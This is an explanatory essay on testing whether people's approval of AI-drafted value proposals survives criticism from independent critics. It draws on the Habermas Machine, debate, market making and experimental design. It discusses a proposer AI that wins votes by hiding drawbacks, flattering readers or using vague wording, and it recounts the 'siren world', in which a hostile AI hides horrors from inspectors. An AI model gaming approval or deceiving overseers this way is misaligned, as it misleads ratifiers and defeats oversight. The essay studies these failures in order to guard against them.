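# Testing human approval of AI-drafted value proposals with adversarial critics

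## AI-drafted value proposals and the trouble with approval

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write down how they want those models to behave. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI maintains the Model Spec. Lawfare points out that the companies' employees write most of this text, though they consult some outsiders. Giving the general public a say is difficult because human editors cannot easily turn the views of millions of people into one document, but a language model can at least attempt it. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), the political theorist Landemore called for AI companies to consult their hundreds of millions of users and have their best models draft a global constitution for AI that most people in the world would find acceptable.

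A value proposal is a statement of values or principles that an AI system drafts and people then approve or reject, as a guide for AI behaviour or collective decisions. The proposer is the AI system that drafts it and may also argue for it, and a ratifier is a person whose approval it needs. Requiring approval before a proposal takes effect is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the proposer may draft the text to win approval. A vote count doesn't show whether ratifiers approved a proposal because it is sound or only because it was written to persuade them.

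### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine is a working example. Researchers mostly at Google DeepMind built it and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that tested it with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. The questions were about public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or privatise the National Health Service, rather than how AI should behave.

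Participants worked in groups of about five. Each spent five minutes privately writing an opinion on the question, with an average length of 65 words. The machine used these opinions to generate candidate "group statements", which the participants rated and ranked. Each participant then privately wrote a critique of the winning statement. The machine generated a new set of statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner. The participants ranked these too, then each chose between the first winner and the winning revision. Each question took about 15 minutes.

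The machine uses two language models. The larger one writes sixteen candidate statements. The smaller one, which the researchers trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each member of the group would rank all sixteen. A voting rule then combines the predicted rankings to pick one winner. If the group is to see several statements, the machine repeats the whole procedure for each one. Every statement that people read was therefore chosen over fifteen others for its predicted approval. Tessler and colleagues say openly that they designed the statements to maximise what they call endorsement.

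The design worked by that measure. In 75 groups, the researchers randomly picked one member as a human mediator, trained them to write group statements, and promised a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. Deliberation through the machine also left groups less divided. The gap between the shares of members on each side of a question grew by about eight percentage points, but did not change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions.

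In three cohorts, participants preferred the statement revised after criticism to the initial one in 64 to 68 per cent of final choices. The revision might have won because it came later, so the researchers ran another experiment with 50 groups. Some of the second-round statements came from a version of the machine that had not received the critiques, and the groups ranked these lower than the statements that drew on them. The revisions also gave more weight to minority opinions. Dissenters made up 29 per cent of a divided group on average, and their opinions carried a weight of 0.36 in the revised text. This suggests that the machine answered at least some objections by changing the substance of the statement, not just by softening the wording.

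Even so, the participants' critiques go to the machine to improve its next draft, and no participant hears another argue against the statement. Nobody is assigned to find the strongest objection, and the final choice is between two texts the machine wrote. The process does not bring in outside knowledge either. The study, published in *Science*, acknowledges that the machine cannot check facts and that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. Its virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, demographically matched to the UK population, left out the fact-finding and expert testimony that such assemblies usually include. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) states the same limit in a sample disclosure sheet for the machine: the system does not inform participants, and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed.

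*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument, based on Habermas's own theory, that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation. Tessler and colleagues' partial reply is that a group statement can record a settled disagreement rather than a single view. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) develops this idea, suggesting that such a system could produce an agenda listing what a group agrees on and what it still disputes. An agenda would reflect the group's opinions more accurately, but it would not show whether members would still agree on the agreed points after hearing a good objection.

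### When the public approves values for AI

The Habermas Machine dealt with policy questions. Two other exercises asked people about the values of AI systems. They differ in how much of the drafting an AI did.

In the first, people wrote the rules themselves. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company and asked them for principles that should govern a chatbot. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation, and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then sorted voters into two opinion groups, A and B, and scored each statement s by its "group-aware consensus":

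GAC(s) = P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s)

Here P(agree | A, s) is the estimated probability that a random member of group A agrees with the statement. Multiplying the groups' probabilities protects the smaller group. A statement scores only 0.5 if all of group A and half of group B agree with it, but about 0.72 if 85 per cent of each group agrees. The cut-off for the constitution was roughly 0.72. The researchers merged and reworded the surviving statements and trained a model on them.

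OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise in which an AI system came closer to the role of proposer. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible chatbot answers to each of a series of prompts, but they did not review the Model Spec itself. A separate AI model ranked the same answers as the Spec seemed to require, and it agreed with the participants about 80 per cent of the time. Where they disagreed, OpenAI tried having a researcher propose changes to the Spec and, separately, having a reasoning model do so. The reasoning model tested whether each of its changes brought the ranking closer to the participants' and kept those that did. OpenAI's staff reviewed the proposals and rejected some of them.

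Neither exercise included organised opposition. Participants in the first could vote "disagree", but a vote doesn't include an argument, and neither account mentions anyone assigned to point out what might be wrong with a popular principle. Huang and colleagues suggest adding deliberation between participants in future, and they left conflicts between principles for the trained model to resolve. A participant could therefore approve both helpfulness and caution without considering a case where the two conflict. OpenAI lists a similar limitation, since its participants judged differences in behaviour in isolation, and adds that it did not take the final proposals back to them for validation.

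The absence matters more as AI systems do more of the drafting. Landemore favours AI drafting as a fast first step, but worries that a single draft by one model would leave "no independent adversarial record" to check it against later. She suggests having a team of models discuss the draft, since their disagreements might leave a record of the positions they took and abandoned, though she concedes that a few companies would still control all the models. She wants slower human deliberation to follow, with the power to amend or replace the draft.

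### What a search for the best-liked draft finds

The siren world, a thought experiment from AI safety research, is an extreme case of this worry. In it, a superintelligent AI is secretly hostile but can only design possible futures and show them to human inspectors. If the inspectors approve a future, it comes about. The AI's best strategy is to design a future that looks irresistible wherever the inspectors will look, and to hide its horrors at a level of complexity they will never reach.

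If such a future is possible at all, an unrestricted search for the future that inspectors like best might find it even without a hostile designer. The search is even more likely to find a "marketing world", which conceals no evil but in which every feature exists to impress the inspector. A future designed to be good would rarely rank first, because it would be competing with futures designed solely to look good.

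The argument applies to documents as well as to whole futures. Suppose that a proposer generates 1,000 versions of a set of principles, and that 200 of them would each win approval from a majority of ratifiers. Of these, 190 state their drawbacks openly and win between 55 and 80 per cent of the vote. The other ten leave out a serious drawback and win 85 per cent, since readers find less to object to. Someone who picks at random from the 200 gets a defective draft 5 per cent of the time, while someone who picks the draft with the most votes always gets one. The figures are invented, but the same problem arises even if only a few drafts are defective, as long as they score highest.

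A proposal can gain approval by leaving out its drawbacks. A preamble that praises the reader's wisdom and fairness may also raise the vote without changing a single rule. Vague wording can have the same effect. People who would disagree about every application of "respect human dignity" can all vote for the phrase, and Huang and colleagues warn that participants may agree on a high-level principle and disagree about how to implement it. The proposer doesn't have to intend any of this, because selecting proposals by approval will favor these features wherever they raise the score.

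A simple model shows how bad the problem gets, and when. Write a draft's approval score as A = Q + G, where Q is its soundness and G, for gloss, is whatever appeal it has for other reasons. Let Q and G vary across drafts on independent bell curves, each with an average of zero, and with standard deviations q and g. The expected soundness of a draft with score A is then

E[Q | A] = A × q² / (q² + g²)

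If drafts vary as much in gloss as in soundness, half of the best-liked draft's lead in approval comes from soundness. Choosing from more drafts also helps in this case. The best-liked of 16 drafts is on average about 1.2 standard deviations sounder than a typical draft, and the best-liked of 1,000 about 2.3. If gloss varies twice as much as soundness, only a fifth of the lead comes from soundness. In both cases approval is some evidence of quality, though weaker than it looks.

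Choosing the best-liked draft can reduce soundness when gloss comes at the expense of soundness, as it does when a draft gains votes by hiding a drawback. If gloss is still twice as variable as soundness and the two have a correlation of −0.75, the best-liked of 1,000 drafts is on average about 1.1 standard deviations less sound than a typical draft, and a longer search makes it worse. With this spread, any correlation below −0.5 produces a loss. Nobody has measured these quantities for real value proposals, so a ratifier cannot use the model to determine which case applies, and a high vote is compatible with all of them.

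The Habermas Machine results show mild signs of gloss. The length of a statement affected participants' rankings and ratings, and the machine's statements ran to about 126 words, against 105 for the human mediators'. Participants still preferred the machine's text after the researchers controlled for length. When 155 outside raters compared the statements, they found the machine's clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority view, but saw no significant difference in whether the two kinds summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority. Some of the machine's advantage may therefore come from good writing, which is a merit but not the same as soundness. Choosing among sixteen candidates is a small search, but selection had already begun when the researchers trained the drafting model on statements that previous groups had rated highly.

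Honest drafts are at a disadvantage when a proposer searches for the draft people like best, because they have to include their drawbacks and competing drafts do not. A wide search will probably still find plenty of honest drafts that people like, since concealment takes extra work. The proposer could instead take the first draft that clears a reasonable bar. This removes the pressure to make a proposal look better than it is, but adds no pressure to make it sound. The ratifiers also see only the finished text, so they usually cannot tell whether it was the proposer's first attempt or the winner among thousands. Adding filters helps less if the proposer can run drafts through them in advance, because the search can then select for drafts that pass.

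### Approval and endorsement

Approval is a ratifier's recorded yes to a proposal at one moment. Endorsement is approval that would hold after the ratifier understood the proposal and the best objections to it. Tessler and colleagues use "endorsement" for a rating given soon after reading, which is approval as defined here. They note that participants may accept a group statement because it seems the outcome of a fair process, even if it does not fully match their own view. That is a respectable reason to approve, but someone who sees only the rating cannot tell whether the participant approved for that reason, agreed with the content, or liked the prose.

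Suppose a ratifier approves the principle that an AI assistant should always respect a person's own choices. She then learns that, as written, it would have the assistant help a compulsive gambler move his savings into a betting account. If she thinks about the case and still says yes, we have some reason to think she endorses the principle. If she withdraws, and what she heard was true and relevant, her first yes was only approval. Either way, we learn something from her response to the objection that we could not learn from her first answer.

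The proposer is a poor source of such objections because it can choose the ones that its draft handles well. They have to come from a critic, a human or AI system assigned to argue against the proposal. The critic addresses the ratifiers while the text stays fixed, whereas a participant in the Habermas Machine sends a critique to the drafter, which uses it to improve the text.

In the critique test, the testers first record whether each ratifier approves the finished proposal. They then present the ratifiers with strong counterarguments from critics independent of the proposer, record their approval or disapproval again, and compare the two answers.

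## What surviving criticism is meant to show

The critique test can only record the answers ratifiers actually give, but endorsement depends on the answers they would give if they understood the best objections. Philosophers have long used such hypothetical answers as a standard for beliefs and values, and the differences between their versions matter for the test.

### Mill, Rawls and Brandt

In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defended free discussion by arguing that people make mistakes but can correct them. Experience alone isn't enough, because people also have to discuss what it means. A person can therefore rely on an opinion only if others are free to attack it. Mill wrote that the beliefs we have most reason to hold rest on "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded".

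Mill's example is the devil's advocate, whom the Catholic Church heard before it declared anyone a saint. This official did much the same job as a critic in the critique test, but Mill's invitation to object is open to everyone and has no time limit. He also thought that people whose judgement deserves confidence have accepted whatever was just in the criticism and worked out for themselves what was wrong with the rest. Even if a challenge fails, he held, "we are far enough from certainty still", and have only done the best that human reason allows at the time.

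Mill was writing about opinions that are true or false. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), applied a similar standard to moral principles. He started from considered judgements, the moral judgements a person makes calmly and confidently, with nothing to gain. The person compares these with general principles and adjusts whichever seems less secure until the two fit, a state Rawls called reflective equilibrium. The equilibrium is narrow if she has only made her existing views consistent, and wide if she has also weighed rival moral conceptions and the philosophical arguments for them, which may leave her with quite different views. Rawls doubted that anyone could reach the wide kind, since nobody can examine every argument.

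A ratifier who finds that a proposal matches her views has at best reached narrow reflective equilibrium. Critics can move her towards wide reflective equilibrium by raising cases and rival principles she had not considered.

In Richard Brandt's version, from *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Velleman (1988) explains that this means all the information that is both available and relevant. Nobody praises or blames the desire during this process. Someone who has avoided dogs since one bit her in childhood might stop minding them after thinking often and vividly about how rarely dogs bite, which would show that her aversion was irrational. If the aversion survives, it counts as rational, as does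 any other desire that survives, whatever its object.

A critic who mentions a drawback only once, in the abstract, does little to test the ratifier's approval. The ratifier may know that a clause would make an assistant refuse many medical questions, yet give that fact no weight until she reads about a particular patient. But one patient is easier to picture than a small extra risk for millions of people, so vivid criticism may favour the side whose concerns are easier to picture.

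### Reflective judgement in AI alignment

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) brought this standard into AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people want. One way to align a system is to ask people many questions about which actions or outcomes are better and train a model on the answers. Irving and Askell don't expect people's direct answers to be reliable, because people have cognitive and ethical biases, often lack specialist knowledge, and cannot think through a very large problem in the time they have. Alignment could instead mean matching the answer a person would give if she had help avoiding her biases, access to all the knowledge in the world, and as long as she liked to think.

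Nobody can ask that person anything, but Irving and Askell suggest that real people may answer less accurately when asked "Do you prefer A or B?" than when asked "Do you prefer A or B in light of argument S?" The critique test uses the first form before the critics speak and the second form after.

Irving and Askell doubt that reflective equilibrium is a well-defined concept for actual humans. The concept suggests that each of us has a rational person inside who is merely obscured by errors, and they quote the economist Robert Sugden, who denies this. Moral judgement draws on many areas of the brain, and reasoning plays only a limited part in it. If there is no inner reasoner, an argument meant to reveal someone's view may instead help to create it.

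Irving and Askell also expect argument to help some people and harm others. In debate, their proposed way of approximating reflective judgement, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a human judges between them. A biased judge who adjusts when someone points out the bias should do better with the arguments than without them, while one who welcomes anything that confirms the bias should do worse. This is an intuition rather than a finding, but if it is correct, hearing critics brings only some ratifiers closer to the answer they would give on reflection.

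### Market making

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, turned the standard into a procedure. It uses a human and two AI models, a predictor and an adversary. For a yes-or-no question it runs as follows:

1. The predictor estimates the probability that the human will answer yes at the end of the procedure.
2. The adversary writes the argument that will move this prediction furthest, in either direction.
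3. The predictor reads the argument, along with any earlier ones, and predicts again.
4. The adversary and the predictor continue until the predictions stop changing. The human then gives a final view in light of all the arguments.

Training rewards the predictor for matching the human's final view, and the adversary for the size of each change it causes. Hubinger would then discard the adversary and keep the predictor. Ideally, it could immediately predict what the human would think after hearing everything relevant.

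The name comes from prediction markets, where people buy shares that pay a dollar if some event happens. Suppose a "yes" share costs 80 cents and a "no" share 20 cents, and a trader knows an argument that would lower the probability of yes to 50 per cent. She buys "no" shares and makes the argument. Each share is now worth 50 cents, so every dollar she spent has become $2.50. If the argument had lowered the probability only to 78 per cent, every dollar would have become $1.10. Traders therefore look for the arguments that move the price most, and a steady price suggests that they have run out of arguments that would move it.

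Hubinger describes the stopping point in words. To write it as a formula, let T be the question together with the arguments so far, M(T) the prediction based on them, and A the set of arguments that the adversary could offer next. The procedure stops when

max over x in A of |M(T + x) − M(T)| ≤ ε

Here T + x is the record with argument x added, and ε is the largest negligible change. The condition holds when no remaining argument would change the prediction by more than ε.

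In this example, the clause is "The assistant never reveals what a user tells it in confidence", and ε is 0.05. The predictor initially gives a ratifier a 0.80 chance of eventually approving the clause. Three arguments are available. "Threat" is the argument that the clause would protect a user who reveals a plan to hurt someone. "Refuge" is that a woman hiding from a violent partner may ask for help only if she is sure of secrecy. "Logs" is that the company's staff can read the conversations anyway. The table gives the new prediction each argument would produce. All the figures are invented, and repeating an argument has no effect.

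| Argument | Round 1, from 0.80 | Round 2, from 0.45 | Round 3, from 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0.45 | used | used |
| Refuge | 0.84 | 0.62 | used |
| Logs | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.59 |

In round 1 the adversary chooses Threat, which moves the prediction by 0.35. In round 2 it chooses Refuge, which would have had little effect in round 1 but now answers Threat, and the prediction recovers by 0.17. In round 3 only Logs is left. It would move the prediction by 0.03, which is less than ε, so the procedure stops at 0.62. A perfect predictor would have given 0.62 at the start, because it is meant to predict the ratifier's final view.

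The adversary changed sides in round 2, which a critic in the critique test would not do. A ratifier who had heard only Threat might have withdrawn her approval even though a good reply was available, and that withdrawal would be as provisional as her first approval.

The stopping condition also tests only one argument at a time. Suppose ten more objections would each lower the prediction by 0.03. Together they would lower it from 0.62 to 0.32, but the procedure stops before the ratifier hears any of them. Hubinger worries about a related problem, that an adversary might release its evidence in small pieces to collect a reward for each. He therefore requires the adversary to be "myopic", so that it optimizes only for the next change in the prediction and has no reason to hold evidence back.

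Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simplified version in which the same language model played both roles and no human took part. They stopped when the last three predictions lay within 0.2 of one another, or after ten rounds. This rule is loose, because predictions of 0.68, 0.59 and 0.50 would satisfy it even though another drop of 0.09 would turn a yes into a no.

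Gho and colleagues then checked the final answers against the labels in existing datasets. On questions about justice, average accuracy rose by almost 10 per cent for the Qwen family of models but fell by about 1 per cent for the GPT and Llama families. On everyday dilemmas from online advice forums, it rose by about 6 per cent for Qwen and 1 per cent for the other two. So the procedure can improve some models' answers to moral questions, at least where a dataset supplies the right answer, but a ratifier deciding what she values has no such label to check against.

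### Different routes, different end points

Suppose the ratifier in the example hears Refuge first, instead of Threat, and comes to see secrecy as a promise to vulnerable people. She then treats Threat as a rare exception, and the prediction falls only from 0.84 to 0.74. If Logs would now lower it by just 0.02, the procedure stops at 0.74. Both 0.74 and the original 0.62 satisfy the stopping condition, but if the testers required 0.70, the clause would pass in this order and fail in the original one.

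Experimenters have measured order effects in real moral judgements. Hubinger's adversary fixes the order by always choosing the argument that moves the prediction most, but this doesn't make the resulting end point more authoritative than others, and hearing the most shocking argument first may be a poor way to think.

People can also reflect in different ways. One person trusts her reactions to particular cases and revises her principles to fit them, while another does the reverse. Some people think best alone and others in discussion. The same person might reach a different stable view depending on how she reflects. Horne (2022) argues in *Too many cooks* that idealising a person generates too many ideal selves to give her a determinate answer about what to do. Horne then looks for a way to assess those selves' verdicts.

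For a factual question, we could choose the method of reflection that most often finds the truth. We can't do that for values if a value is right for someone because it would survive her reflection, since there is then no separate answer to check the method against. We could let her choose the method, but she may be undecided about that too. Her approval of the method afterwards doesn't prove much either, because the method may have shaped the values she judges it by. A recruit who spends a year in the army may come to value obedience and be glad of the training that taught him to, but if he had spent the year in a commune, he might have come to value independence and been just as glad of that.

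A ratifier's view may also never settle. A commenter on Hubinger's post suggested that the adversary could find something to say that would change any answer a human gave, even a true one. Hubinger replied that the adversary would have no lasting reason to use a misleading argument if another argument could undo its effect. That is plausible for arithmetic, where a person can check the steps. On a question of values, though, a ratifier might keep changing her mind, and her recorded view would depend on when the testers stopped.

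These problems make the standard less precise, but it is still useful. Depending on how her reflection goes, a person might reach different views about how to balance privacy against safety, yet reject cruelty for its own sake at every possible end point. A clause that she would accept at every plausible end point has a better claim to her endorsement than one she would accept only after hearing the arguments in a favorable order. Irving and Askell expect some disagreement between people and cultures to persist even at reflective equilibrium. Where a decision depends on such a disagreement, they want an AI system to choose an action that is reasonable either way or leave the matter to further human deliberation. If approval of a clause depends on the route reflection takes, the drafters of a value proposal could similarly narrow the clause or leave the question open.

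### Stability and stubbornness

Ratifiers can most easily satisfy the stopping condition by not listening to the critics. If no argument can change a ratifier's mind, the largest possible change is zero and the procedure stops in the first round. Brandt's standard has a similar weakness, since it counts a desire that resists every relevant fact as rational. Some ratifiers have good reasons for not changing their minds. One who refuses to permit torture, whatever the critics say, may have thought about it for years, but her answers before and after the criticism look exactly like those of someone who skipped the critics' text.

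Mill's demand that people work out what is wrong with an objection helps testers learn why someone's approval survived criticism. A ratifier might say, "The clause would protect some dangerous people, but I think it would be worse if frightened people stopped asking for help." She has understood the objection and given a reason for approving anyway. If she can say only that she disagrees, the testers have learned that her approval is stable but not why. Even a good explanation is imperfect evidence, because people can invent reasons for views they hold on other grounds.

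Another reader of Hubinger's post imagined an adversary whose first message persuades the human to ignore everything that follows. The prediction would then never change again, which counts as success under the procedure. Hubinger also concedes that some false arguments may convince people more than any true one, even after they have heard every possible counterargument, so a stable view can still be mistaken.

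### What a finite test can claim

Ideally, testing would stop only once a ratifier's approval had survived every available argument, but real critics present perhaps five or ten. If she still approves, the testers have observed that her approval survives those arguments, presented in that order and form. Whether it would survive others depends on how the critics chose theirs.

Irving and Askell illustrate this with two AI debaters who disagree about whether someone should holiday in Alaska or Bali. The one arguing for Alaska objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The other replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks, and the Alaska debater has no answer. If the Alaska debater is good at predicting which arguments will win, its defeat suggests that it had no better objection to make about the heat, the cost or the jet lag. Otherwise, we learn little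 except that the passport objection failed. Similarly, a ratifier's continued approval is evidence about unspoken objections only to the extent that the critics could find and recognise the best ones.

Even excellent critics are limited to the arguments available at the time. A reader asked Hubinger what his procedure would do if an educated person in 1690 were asked, "Is liberal democracy a good idea?" People have argued about it ever since and still disagree, partly because they do not fully understand matters such as when it is rational to vote. After a fixed number of rounds, the person's answer might be close to random, depending mostly on their background and psychology. Hubinger replied that he would stop at convergence instead, but couldn't say how a trained predictor would handle a question that takes longer to settle than any in its training.

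How AI systems should behave may be a question of this kind. Mill kept his invitation open because a better argument might arrive later, and testers should date the result of a critique test for the same reason. They can report that these ratifiers still approved on that date, after hearing these arguments.

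## How the test is run and how to read its result

Ratifiers can change their answers between two votes for reasons unrelated to the critics. Some answer carelessly the first time, and others reconsider because someone asks them again. To isolate the effect of the criticism, testers need a comparison group that goes through the same routine without hearing any. They also need to know how the same critics affect approval of a proposal with no serious flaws.

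### The procedure

The testers first freeze the text and write down what will count as survival, for example that a majority of ratifiers still approve after the criticism. They then take each ratifier through five steps:

1. She reads the proposal and records a yes or a no, her confidence from 0 to 100, and her reasons in a sentence or two.
2. She answers a few questions that check whether she understood the text.
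3. A computer assigns her at random to one of three groups. The critique group reads the critics' case against the proposal, the neutral group reads an equally long text on another subject, and the reply group reads the critique together with the proposer's answer.
4. She immediately records her approval, confidence and reasons again.
5. She records them once more several weeks later.

Recording ratifiers' confidence can show changes that a yes-or-no vote misses. A ratifier whose confidence falls from 95 to 55 has not reversed her vote, but one more objection might change it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recorded people's judgements and confidence before and after they heard AI systems argue about factual claims on COVID-19. Because those claims had right answers, the researchers could also count harmful reversals, in which someone switched from a correct judgement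 to a wrong one. Testers of a value proposal can rarely do that, since they don't know which vote is correct.

The comprehension questions should use ordinary cases. If a clause promises secrecy, testers can ask whether the assistant would pass a user's remarks to her employer. They should avoid asking about a user who threatens to kill someone, because that would give the ratifier a strong objection before the critics have spoken. Testers can exclude people who fail the check without unbalancing the groups, because the check comes before random assignment. The result then describes only people who understood the text, while the real vote may also include people who did not.

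The neutral text has precedents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) randomly assigned some participants to an AI conversation on a neutral, non-political topic instead of a conversation with a persuader. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) used rephrasing as its control. Participants wrote notes on whether a political post was misleading, and GPT-4 argued against each note, supported it or only rephrased it before they could revise their verdict. A rephrased proposal would suit the critique test less well than a text on an unrelated subject, such as the history of canals, because it would present the proposal a second time.

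The reply group shows whether an objection still lowers approval after the proposer answers it. Suppose approval falls by 24 points in the critique group but by only 6 in the reply group. The proposer may have a good answer, or it may just argue better than the critics. The ratifiers' reasons help distinguish these cases, since someone who found the answer convincing should be able to say what it was. But the reasons aren't conclusive, because a false answer can be just as easy to repeat.

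### Asking for approval twice

The first vote may affect the second, because people who have said yes may want to look consistent. For this reason, many researchers ask for opinions only after participants have read the material. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, argued for asking both before and after. They found no significant difference between the effects that the two designs measured. Asking twice also reduces the number of people needed to detect a fairly small effect, a fifth of a standard deviation, from about 1,000 to between 200 and 600.

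Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, tested whether asking people's views beforehand changes the measured effect, using six established survey experiments with 13,163 US adults. In one experiment, some people learned that foreign aid takes up only about 1 per cent of the federal budget. In a polling organisation's randomly recruited sample, this raised support for aid, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.089 among people asked only afterwards and by 0.065 among those also asked beforehand. Across all six experiments, asking first shrank the measured effect by about 20 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 11.5 to 28.5 per cent). It also roughly halved the standard error, a measure of how much an estimate varies by chance.

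If the critique test behaves the same way, a drop in approval that should be 30 points will appear as 24. Testers can't detect this from the neutral group, because a text about canals has no real effect to shrink. They can measure it by adding a group that skips the first vote, reads the critique and votes once. *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* provides another reason to add this group. In its two survey experiments, asking twice gave people an opportunity to revise their answers and produced larger effects, not smaller ones.

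Testers should also compare the recorded answers rather than ask ratifiers whether they changed their minds. In the experiments where Jordan and colleagues could check, 30 per cent of answers changed, and half of the people whose answers changed said their view had stayed about the same.

### What "sound" can mean

In this test, a proposal is sound if it has no defect that its ratifiers would consider sufficient reason to reject it once they saw the defect clearly. This standard is narrower than moral correctness because there is no agreed set of correct values to check a proposal against.

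Some defects meet this description whatever moral theory a ratifier holds. For example, two clauses may require opposite actions in the same case, or the text may hide a clause's drawbacks, which most people want to know before they approve it. Other defects depend on who the ratifiers are. One public might see no harm in letting an assistant mock religion while another finds it unacceptable, so the testers can only call the proposal sound for a particular group.

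A proposal can be sound by this definition even if the whole group is mistaken. An assembly of slaveholders, for example, might have heard every objection to slavery and still approved a proposal endorsing it. The critique test can help a group discover what it would reject, but it cannot show that the group is right.

### Calibration proposals

A calibration proposal is one that the testers already know is sound or has a planted flaw. They put it through the same steps, with the same critics but different ratifiers, to learn how much those critics rightly lower approval of flawed proposals and wrongly lower approval of sound ones.

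Skilled critics can lower approval of almost anything, because every set of principles has drawbacks they can dwell on. Suppose 80 per cent of ratifiers first approve a draft. Approval then falls by 26 points in the critique group and 2 in the neutral group, so the criticism accounts for 24. The same critics then attack a sound proposal that also starts at 80 per cent. Approval falls by 22 points, or 20 after subtracting the neutral group's 2. Only 4 of the draft's 24 points are therefore evidence against the draft in particular.

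Even those four points may be noise. With 500 ratifiers in each of the four groups, the margin of error is about eight points either way if only their second votes are used. Including their first votes could halve that to about four, as it did for Jordan and colleagues. A single sound proposal is also an unreliable baseline. If three sound proposals lose 12, 20 and 28 points, a draft that loses 24 is within their range. The sound proposals should match the draft in subject, length and initial approval, since a proposal that starts at 90 per cent can lose more points than one that starts at 55.

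Researchers who test software have met the same problem. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) studied a system that answers questions by querying a database, and an automatic score that decides which answers to withhold. The researchers planted 480 errors in correct answers. The checks that relied on an AI judge withheld 70 to 90 per cent of the altered answers, but the score had already withheld between a third and two-fifths of the same answers before the errors were planted, so the errors explain only part of that rate. *EngTrace* (2025), which tests AI judges of engineering calculations, builds the comparison into its scoring. A judge sees a step with a planted defect and, separately, the same step without it, and gets credit only if it flags the defective version and not the other.

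Flawed calibration proposals should vary in difficulty. In an easy one, clause 2 might require the assistant to always tell users which restrictions it is under, while clause 9 forbids it from ever revealing a company's instructions. A harder one might require the assistant to protect users from distress, but define distress so broadly that the assistant would withhold a cancer diagnosis. A critic who finds the contradiction in the first may still miss the harm caused by the broad definition in the second. In *EngTrace*, the four AI judges marked at most about a third of the conceptual defects as errors, even though every defect misstated a rule, criterion or formula.

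The testers also need to confirm that the flaw they planted is real. They could adopt the procedure from *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether AI models can spot flaws in the design of machine-learning experiments. Reviewers see a published design beside a copy with an added flaw, without knowing which is which, and choose the sounder one or answer "Unclear". They then learn what the flaw was and judge whether it was fair and consequential. For a value proposal, the reviewers should come from the same population as the ratifiers, because the definition of soundness depends on what the ratifiers would reject.

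Planted flaws are usually easier to find than natural ones. The database score withheld only 43.7 per cent of the wrong answers that the system produced by itself. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) tested AI code critics on both bugs that people had inserted on purpose and bugs that people had found in existing code. Testers of value proposals could likewise include principles that an organisation adopted in good faith and later withdrew because they caused harm.

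Critics must not be able to tell which proposals are calibrations, or they may try harder on those. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, reports a similar mistake. The researchers mixed invented claims into the material an AI model was scoring, but gave them labels beginning with "SEED", which the model could recognise as the mark of a fake. The study's planted-defect result also did not hold up once the researchers corrected for clustering, the tendency of observations from the same source to resemble one another. Responses from a thousand ratifiers who read the same calibration proposal are clustered too, so they reveal a lot about that proposal but little about how the critics would do on another.

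Having every ratifier judge both the draft and a calibration proposal doubles the data but risks carryover, where the first task changes how people respond to the second. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that if half the participants take the tasks in each order, the combined estimate equals the true difference plus half the gap between the two carryover effects. Suppose the draft truly loses 4 points more than a sound calibration proposal. Ratifiers who have already seen critics attack the sound proposal become suspicious, and the draft loses another 6 points among them, while the reverse order has no such effect. The testers would then report a difference of 7 points instead of 4. Liu and Zhang warn against relying on a statistical test for carryover because it often misses the effect. Using separate ratifiers for each proposal avoids carryover.

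The most useful calibration proposal may be a copy of the draft with one flaw added and its tone, preamble and persuasive devices unchanged. If the critics cannot get the flawed copy rejected, their failure to get the original rejected is little evidence that it is sound.

### Order and delay

*Dynamic Public Opinion* (Chong and Druckman, 2010) reports two experiments on how people respond to competing political messages. When the messages arrived together, they largely cancelled out. When days or weeks separated them, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who processed the information more deliberately held steadier opinions and gave more weight to what they had heard first.

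In the critique group, the critics speak last before the second vote, which may favour them. The proposer would have the same advantage in the reply group if its reply always came after the critique. Testers can avoid this by printing the critique and the reply side by side and randomising which is on the left. The first vote may favour the draft, because writing down her reasons for approving it makes a ratifier think about it more carefully than she might have otherwise, which may make her hold on to her view.

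The delayed vote can be hard to interpret. Suppose approval falls from 80 per cent to 54 after the critique and rises to 72 a month later. The ratifiers may have considered the objection and decided they could accept it, or they may have forgotten it. To find out which, the testers can give a random half of them a one-page reminder of both sides before the last vote. If approval is 56 per cent among those who read the reminder and 72 among the rest, forgetting explains most of the recovery.

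Endorsement requires the ratifier to understand the objections when she approves, so the delayed vote with a reminder comes closest to measuring it. The testers should decide in advance which vote will count. Otherwise, someone who wants the proposal to pass can choose whichever of the three votes favors it.

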